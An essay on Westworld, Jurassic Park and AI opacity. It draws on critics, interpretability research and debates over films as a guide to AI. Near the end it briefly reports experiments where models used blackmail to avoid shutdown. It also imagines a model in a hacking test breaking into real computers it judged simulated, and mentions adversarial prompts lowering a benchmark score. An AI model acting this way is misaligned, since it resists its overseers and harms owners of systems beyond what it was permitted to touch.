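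The novel Jurassic Park adds a character who claims to know in advance that the park will fail. Ian Malcolm is a mathematician, and his argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems that follow fixed rules but in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Weather is the usual example. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of 0.1 percent today will exceed 100 percent in ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days. Malcolm thinks an island of living animals is such a system, and that Hammond's plan to control it must therefore fail.

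Malcolm's mathematics is sound, but it doesn't prove that the park must fail. It limits prediction, and people can control many things they can't predict. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting draughts, and zookeepers can contain a tiger without predicting where in its cage it will be. Malcolm also needs to show that the animals will eventually get past any barrier, which is a claim about biology and engineering. They do get past the barriers on Hammond's island, but that isn't evidence for the claim, because Crichton chose the plot.

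Malcolm is more convincing when he looks at the park's data. The staff are sure that the dinosaurs can't breed, because they made them all female. But Malcolm has seen a graph of the heights of one small species, and it has a single smooth hump. The park released these animals in three batches, six months apart, so the graph should have three humps. A breeding population would produce a single hump.

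The park's computer should have detected that the dinosaurs were breeding, since it continually counts them using cameras and motion sensors. But its programmers were worried about losing dinosaurs, so they had the user enter the expected number, and the program stops counting when it reaches that number. The expected number is 238, so the count is always 238. At Malcolm's suggestion the staff enter 239, and the program finds 239. When they enter 300, it finds 292, which is 54 more animals than anyone thought the park had. More than half of the extra animals are velociraptors, the most dangerous species on the island, which number 37 instead of eight. The geneticists had patched gaps in the dinosaur DNA with DNA from frogs, some of which can change sex.

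The supervisors at Delos monitored their park better than Hammond's staff did in Jurassic Park. They counted every malfunction, so they saw the rate climb past their prediction. Hammond's staff relied on a count of dinosaurs that could fall below the predicted number but never exceed it, and when the two matched, they took it as proof that all was well.

Gary Hoppenstand, another critic in Bigliardi's survey, regards Malcolm as Crichton's stand-in and says his theory "predicts unpredictability". Bigliardi sees a forerunner of Malcolm in the supervisor who suggested a disease of machinery. Both men's colleagues dismiss their warnings. But the supervisor offered a tentative comparison based on six weeks of breakdowns, while Malcolm had condemned the park in a report before it was built.

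The dinosaurs in the novel Jurassic Park behave like ordinary animals. They eat, breed and defend their nests, and near the end some of the raptors seem to want to migrate. They have no quarrel with Hammond. A tyrannosaur attacks because it is hungry, so its behaviour doesn't pose the puzzle that the Gunslinger's does. Steven Spielberg's 1993 film, for which Crichton shared the screenplay credit with David Koepp, keeps Malcolm and the power failure but drops the counting program. In the film, a palaeontologist discovers the breeding by finding a nest of hatched eggs.

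### The HBO series

Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy's *Westworld* began on HBO in October 2016. Its robots are called hosts, and guests pay $40,000 a day to visit. In /Film's *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy*, the interviewer described Crichton's film as more of a "springboard" for the series. That is fair, because Nolan and Joy kept the resort but shifted the story's focus from the guests to the hosts.

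Nolan and Joy shift the focus from the guests to the hosts in the first episode. Teddy, a host whom viewers are likely to mistake for a guest, arrives by train among the visitors, much as Peter and John arrived at Delos. He meets Dolores, a rancher's daughter. That night a paying guest dressed in black attacks her home. Teddy shoots at him, but the bullets have no effect, and the man kills Teddy. The next morning Teddy is back on the train with no memory of his death. Crichton's 1973 film showed crews repairing the Gunslinger but followed the men who shot it, whereas Nolan and Joy follow the hosts as they repeat the same day.

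In the series, Ed Harris plays the man in black, who takes over the Gunslinger's costume. /Film's *Westworld Movie Remake In The Works After HBO's Cancellation* notes that Nolan and Joy gave him a deep backstory, and most of it concerns what the park has done to him. He first came as a polite young man, reluctant to hurt anyone, and has kept coming for some thirty years. In the film, Peter Martin went from nervous lawyer to happy gunfighter in two days, and then the robots broke down. The man in black is what Martin might have become if the robots had kept working.

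The trouble starts with what seems to be a software fault. Robert Ford, who founded the park with a partner named Arnold, has given some hosts small gestures called "reveries", which draw on memories that the staff thought they had erased. Some hosts begin to depart from their scripts. Dolores's father finds a guest's photograph of a modern city, breaks down, and whispers a line of Shakespeare to her. She later repeats it to Maeve, who runs the brothel, and Maeve starts to remember her earlier lives. This spread from host to host resembles the infection that the supervisor in the film guessed at. Nolan, who connects the film with the first computer virus, clearly had that scene in mind.

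By the end of the season, the fault turns out to be partly Ford's design. Arnold had come to believe that the hosts could become conscious, and he tried to stop the park from opening by having Dolores kill him. Ford opened it anyway, came to think that Arnold had been right, and spent years preparing the hosts to fight back. In the last episode, as the company's board is forcing him out, he announces a new story at a party. Dolores shoots him in front of the guests, and other hosts open fire.

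It is harder to say how much of this rebellion the hosts chose for themselves. Ford gives Dolores her memories and the gun, but she seems to decide for herself to use it. Maeve learns that someone programmed her escape from the park, down to the train she is to board. She boards it, then gets off to look for a host who was once her daughter, apparently the first thing she does that nobody planned.

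In the HBO series, the staff don't understand what is happening because their employer, Ford, is hiding it from them, and a better investigation could have uncovered his plan. In the 1973 film, nobody at Delos was hiding anything, and the investigators still found no cause. Nolan and Joy also make the robots' motive explicit. The hosts resent their treatment and can remember it in detail, whereas critics could only guess that the film's Gunslinger resented how it was treated.

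Later seasons move from the park to the outside world. The series won nine Emmys, according to TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp*, but became harder to follow. HBO cancelled it in 2022 after four seasons, abandoning a planned fifth, and then removed it from its streaming service. The first season has kept its reputation. Walton (2026), in *HBO's Remake of a Classic Sci-Fi Film Turns 10*, ranks it among the best television adaptations of a film.

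### The planned remake

In May 2026 Deadline reported that Koepp was writing a new *Westworld* film for Warner Bros. Film Stories' *Westworld remake in the offing; David Koepp writing the script* quotes the report as saying he was "going straight back to Crichton's original film". Film Stories guesses, reasonably but from this phrase alone, that the film will be a lean thriller. Inverse wondered whether Spielberg might direct, but TheWrap wrote that no director was considering the project, contrary to an earlier report.

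The film has made little visible progress since. A Chinese report in late August, 新浪娱乐's *《西部世界》宣布拍新电影 大卫·凯普编剧* (2026), still contained no plot details. The studio changed hands on 6 October, when Paramount completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*). New owners often review the projects they inherit. By early December the studio had announced no director, cast or release date, and Koepp had not said whether his robots will have a motive for what they do.

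## What the film says about machines their makers do not understand

Crichton never states a motive for the robots or a cause for their breakdown. Critics have since suggested both, with explanations ranging from software errors to the Vietnam War.

### Malfunction or revolt

Daniel Dinello's *Technophobia!* (2005), a survey of threatening technology in science fiction, groups *Westworld* with stories of machines out of control. Dinello uses "technophobia" to mean a dislike or suspicion of technology, which can be rational. According to Bigliardi, Dinello thinks the film points to the "uncontrollable and devastating software errors" that a vast system can produce, and to technology that its own creators no longer understand. This reading fits the supervisor's admission that the staff don't know exactly how the robots work, but not the deaths in the control room, where staff suffocate behind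 electric doors that anybody could understand.

Kevin LaGrandeur's complaint that the park lacked checks and failsafe devices explains the problem with the doors, but it explains the robots less well, since the technicians who examined the snake and the maid found no cause. His reading works better alongside the one that the makers didn't understand their machines. If engineers can't tell a safe robot from a dangerous one by looking inside, they have more reason to add safeguards such as a blunt sword for the Black Knight.

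Neither reading explains why so many viewers see an uprising. In *Affect and Machines in the Media*, Kakoudaki separates what the robots do from what they intend. She argues that the killing may be only a malfunction, but it affects audiences like any story of a robot running amok, and such stories draw on fears of racial uprising and class war. Jimena Escudero Pérez, another critic in Bigliardi's survey, notes that the film also leaves open whether other robots deliberately reprogrammed the killers.

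The robots' behaviour gives little support to the idea of a real revolt. They make no demands, and we never see them plan anything together. The Gunslinger shoots the repairman, who has just called it a beautiful machine, as readily as it shoots John, and it still tells Peter to draw, as a gunfighter in a western should. The best evidence is the robot woman in the dungeon, who is still in chains and begging a hero to rescue her when nearly everyone at Delos is dead. If she were in revolt, she would presumably have stopped playing her part.

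The maid's refusal is the hardest case to explain as only a malfunction, because it looks so much like a choice. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes too far when its entry on the HBO series denies that anyone could plausibly turn the 1973 robots into rebelling slaves. Delos owns human-looking beings that its customers may shoot or have sex with, which resembles slavery whether or not the robots feel anything. Kakoudaki's distinction allows for this resemblance, because a malfunction can look like a slave revolt without being one.

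### The customers and the company

Mead and Appelbaum's *Westworld Fantasy and Exploitation* (1975) praises the first half of the film and criticizes the second. They like the night scenes, in which crews clear away the day's dead so that guests never face what they have done, and wonder whether Crichton is mocking an American belief that technology and money can erase any amount of cruelty. They object that the malfunction, because nobody can explain it, becomes "a kind of 'natural' epidemic" with the directors and programmers among its innocent victims. The film then ignores the decision to exploit people's fantasies for profit and shows a good man fighting an evil machine. They compare the audience to a punch-press operator who beats his machine with a wrench because he is tired and angry.

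One serious objection to treating the robots' opacity as the film's main theme is that "nobody understood it" is a convenient thing for a company to say after an accident. But that opacity excuses the supervisors less than Mead and Appelbaum suppose. The supervisors knew that breakdowns were increasing and that a robot snake had bitten a guest, and they could have sent everyone home without knowing why.

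Mead and Appelbaum are less convincing when they treat the robots as a race. They compare the robots' imperfect hands to the physical traits that racists single out, and they think it is no coincidence that Crichton burned his Gunslinger when Americans had napalm and burning protesters in mind. The comparison with racism has some merit, because the hands do show who may be killed. But they note themselves that the published script had the Gunslinger torn apart on a rack, so the fire is the climax partly by accident.

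Busk (2016), in *Westworld: Ideology, Simulation, Spectacle*, describes Delos as selling a past taken from Hollywood, where guests are cowboys and nobles, never serfs or penniless prospectors. The guests want danger that can't hurt them. For Busk, the catastrophe comes when the resort keeps its promise of authenticity and the robots "begin functioning too well".

The idea fits the early incidents surprisingly well. Real rattlesnakes bite, a real medieval maid might refuse a guest, and a real knight with a sword would try to kill his opponent. It doesn't fit the robot that fell over with a suspected bad sensor, or the woman in the dungeon, who is no more lifelike than before. If Busk is right, the supervisors' figures are also puzzling, because a robot that had only become too realistic wouldn't obviously count as a central breakdown.

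Bigliardi thinks the social readings reveal more about the critics' politics than about the film. The film shows no owner of Delos and no board meeting about money. If it condemned the guests, Peter ought to be one of the villains, yet he survives and beats the robot. Bigliardi also argues that Crichton could have represented the collapse of capitalism in many other ways, so the allegory doesn't explain why the technology is frightening. Busk has a fair reply to that last point. A resort that sells guests people to use without guilt needs something that looks like a person but doesn't count as one, and in 1973 the obvious candidate was a robot.

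### Epistemic hubris

Bigliardi's own answer is what he calls epistemic hubris. In Greek tragedy, hubris is pride that offends the gods and brings punishment. Bigliardi's version requires neither gods nor pride. A person has epistemic hubris when he is blind to the limits of his knowledge and believes he knows enough to be in control. Even a modest person can have it, and the disaster follows by ordinary cause and effect.

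Characters in the film often overestimate how well they understand or control their situation. The guests think they understand the resort well enough to relax in it, and the repairman thinks he can escape in a golf cart. In the original script, an advertisement called Delos "the triumph of man's mastery over the environment". Bigliardi adds that none of this is a case against technology. Understanding comes in degrees, people can improve it, and he thinks the robots were well worth building.

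The supervisor's famous line, "We don't know exactly how they work", is a problem for Bigliardi, though, because it shows that the supervisor knows the limits of his knowledge. He says it to a roomful of colleagues, none of whom claims to know better, and the next morning they switch the resort on anyway. Bigliardi can reply that they *act* as if they understood enough, but then "hubris" only means taking a risk that turned out badly. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the builders "seem incompetent rather than hubristic", which fits the electric doors better.

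Bigliardi also stretches the idea of hubris to include the Gunslinger, as a machine that overestimates its own powers. But nothing in the film shows that the robot estimates its powers at all. If the word applies to everyone who loses, we can no longer use it to distinguish careless characters from unlucky ones.

In his introduction to the published script, Crichton wrote that the film "was not intended to be profound" or stupid, and that "our clear goal was entertainment". Inverse calls *Westworld* intentionally shallow, but also more an indictment of capitalism than of AI. Crichton made a similar remark about hoping that audiences had fun, which Mead and Appelbaum took as a sign that he didn't know what he was putting on the screen.

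His statement is evidence against elaborate theories of what he meant. For instance, a tight budget is a much more likely explanation for the film's flaws than Bigliardi's suggestion that Crichton may have left them in on purpose, to teach us about human imperfection. But a thriller can still contain a good idea. Crichton later said that the film was as much about the decision to keep the park open as about anything else, and a director may want to entertain people with that idea.

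### The supervisor's line today

Writers on AI have picked up the supervisor's line about robots "designed by other computers". Afflictor's *The Mysterious Mind Of This Vehicle Points To A Looming Issue* quoted it as a warning about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and ridiculed the notion that we could always pull the plug. In the film, the robots keep running on stored charge after the Delos staff cut the power. For the film's fiftieth anniversary in 2023, The Conversation called *Westworld* an AI dystopia ahead of its time. Paste's *Westworld Saw Machines Supersede Humanity 50 Years Ago* applied the film to generative AI, asking what happens when people build something they barely understand and let it loose. It also compared the robots' hands, which give them away as machines, to the bad hands that AI image generators were then notorious for drawing.

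Matthews (2023) is more doubtful. He thinks people in the 1970s worried about depending on technology that fails, while we worry about technology that becomes too good. He makes an exception for the supervisor's line, which he sees as an early sign of the modern fear.

Developers now say much the same as the supervisor. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Space Daily quotes him as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", which is a remarkable thing for a manufacturer to publish. It also quotes him as calling this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That claim is debatable, since aspirin was on sale for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

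The reasons for this ignorance differ, however. The supervisor blames the use of computers to design the robots. Amodei is writing about neural networks, which would be opaque even if people had written every line of their code. Training stores what a network learns in adjustable numbers called weights, not in the code.

A network with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight that starts at 1, and the training example pairs an input of 2 with a correct output of 6. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. A training rule written by a human raises the weight by 0.4 times the shortfall, to 2.6. The next output is 5.2, so the weight rises to 2.92, and after another round it is 2.984. The weight is approaching 3, a number that nobody typed in. Anyone can see that this network has learned to triple its input, but a large language model has billions of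 weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice if a person could understand its parts but there are too many to go through. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They think large trained models are both, partly because these models set part of their own programs. The film doesn't specify which kind of opacity Delos has. The computers that designed the robots may have left either complete drawings that would take a lifetime to read or no drawings.

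Programmers now use language models to write code, which brings the supervisor's remark about machines designed by computers closer to literal truth. But this isn't why the models are opaque. Code written by an AI is still text that a programmer can read, though there is a danger that nobody will have enough time to read it.

Researchers are also better off than the supervisors because they can inspect every weight in a model and run it again on the same input as often as they like. They have difficulty working out what the numbers mean, which is the aim of interpretability research. In March 2025 Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the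 one, the method taught in school. The supervisors might likewise not have learned much by questioning the Gunslinger.

Such results cover small pieces of a model's behaviour, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that the methods are not yet standardised. Some researchers would rather build models that are easier to read. Bryon Aragam, quoted in SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, says that even the biggest neural network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". OpenAI tried something like this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). Its researchers forced most of a small model's weights to zero, and could then trace the few parts it used to decide whether a piece of Python code needed a single or double closing quotation mark. Such models take far more computing power to train than ordinary models of the same ability,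 so it is unclear whether the approach can work at the size of the models people use.

### Where the comparison fails

Delos's robots work well for a long time and then start to malfunction. An AI model doesn't deteriorate like that, because its weights don't change unless somebody trains it again. Any flaw it has is there from the first day, in every copy, even if it doesn't show until a particular input triggers it. Reports of trouble may still rise from week to week, but probably because more people are using the model or are using it for new things, so a graph of breakdowns like the supervisors' would be a poor guide to the model's condition.

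The malfunction doesn't have to be something that spreads, either, and no one in the film identifies a route. Reactor approves of the film never revealing the cause, but says that the malfunction travels through programming the computers wrote themselves. The idea is neat, but the supervisor mentions design by computers only to explain why he can't rule out a disease. Delos is also a single desert resort that its owners could close. Discover's *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, which discusses the HBO series, points out that AI has no such boundary and is already changing the communities it reaches.

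An AI system could also fail in a way that looks nothing like a sickness. Suppose a developer tests how well a model can break into computers. The developer tells the model that everything it can reach is simulated, but mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet. The model finds evidence that the systems are real, gives it little weight, and breaks into somebody's actual computers.

Such a model would be capable enough to get into the systems and would not be breaking down. Anyone could understand the error that gave it the chance. It would most resemble the guests at Delos, who open fire because the management has told them that it's all pretend. The heat sensor in the guests' guns protects anyone they mistake for a robot, and keeping the test off the internet would give the same protection. It would be harder to explain why the model gave so little weight to the evidence, and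 the supervisor's admission would still apply to that question.

Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and a basic knowledge of what the system does. In one of their examples, a system wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard sees the mistake by checking the video. If the same system controls a weapon that fires by itself, the guard may have no chance to step in. They also warn that a human supervisor is no use without the power to intervene. The film shows a similar problem at Delos, where the controllers were watching the Black Knight on full monitor when it killed the guest.

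### Films as a guide to AI

People disagree about whether anyone should reason about AI from films. Michigan Public (2023) credits HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), with making an impression on the public where scientists had not. The argument for such films is that they have led people who will never read a technical paper to at least think about a machine that won't obey.

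The experts interviewed in Stone (2025), *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, disagree about how seriously to take the old plot in which AI turns on humanity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks we can't dismiss it, because models in experiments have used blackmail to avoid being switched off. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang finds it implausible and suspects that people in Silicon Valley are attributing their own ruthlessness to machines. Emily Bender, a linguist, is more worried about lost privacy, the environmental damage from data centres and chatbots that encourage suicide.

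Research on stories about AI supports some of the sceptics' concern. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about eight common narratives, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two of the eight produced more excitement than concern, and many people felt they had no influence over how AI develops. We can't tell from the survey how much of this comes from films, because people may equally have chosen frightening films to suit fears they already had.

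For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall the moments in 824 works, most of them science fiction, when a machine made an important decision, and asked people which choices they would accept. The fictional machines chose acceptably 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for a current model and 95.8 percent when that model was given written rules to follow. Writers need things to go wrong, so their robots are a poor guide to how real ones will behave. But the real models were only answering questions, and an adversarial prompt cut the score without the rules to 23.3 percent, barely above that of the fictional machines.

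*Westworld* misleads less than most stories about machines turning on people. Its disaster happens because the park's staff keep using robots they can't explain after the robots have started to go wrong, not because a machine hates us or wants power. Unfortunately, most people remember the film for the Gunslinger, the robot that hunts guests.

Films may also influence AI models. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and computers, told Stone that models sometimes behave unethically because they act out stories about rogue AI in their training data. She asked what difference it would make to us whether a model felt threatened or was only playing a part. The difference would matter little to a victim, but engineers could respond to role-playing by trying different training data.
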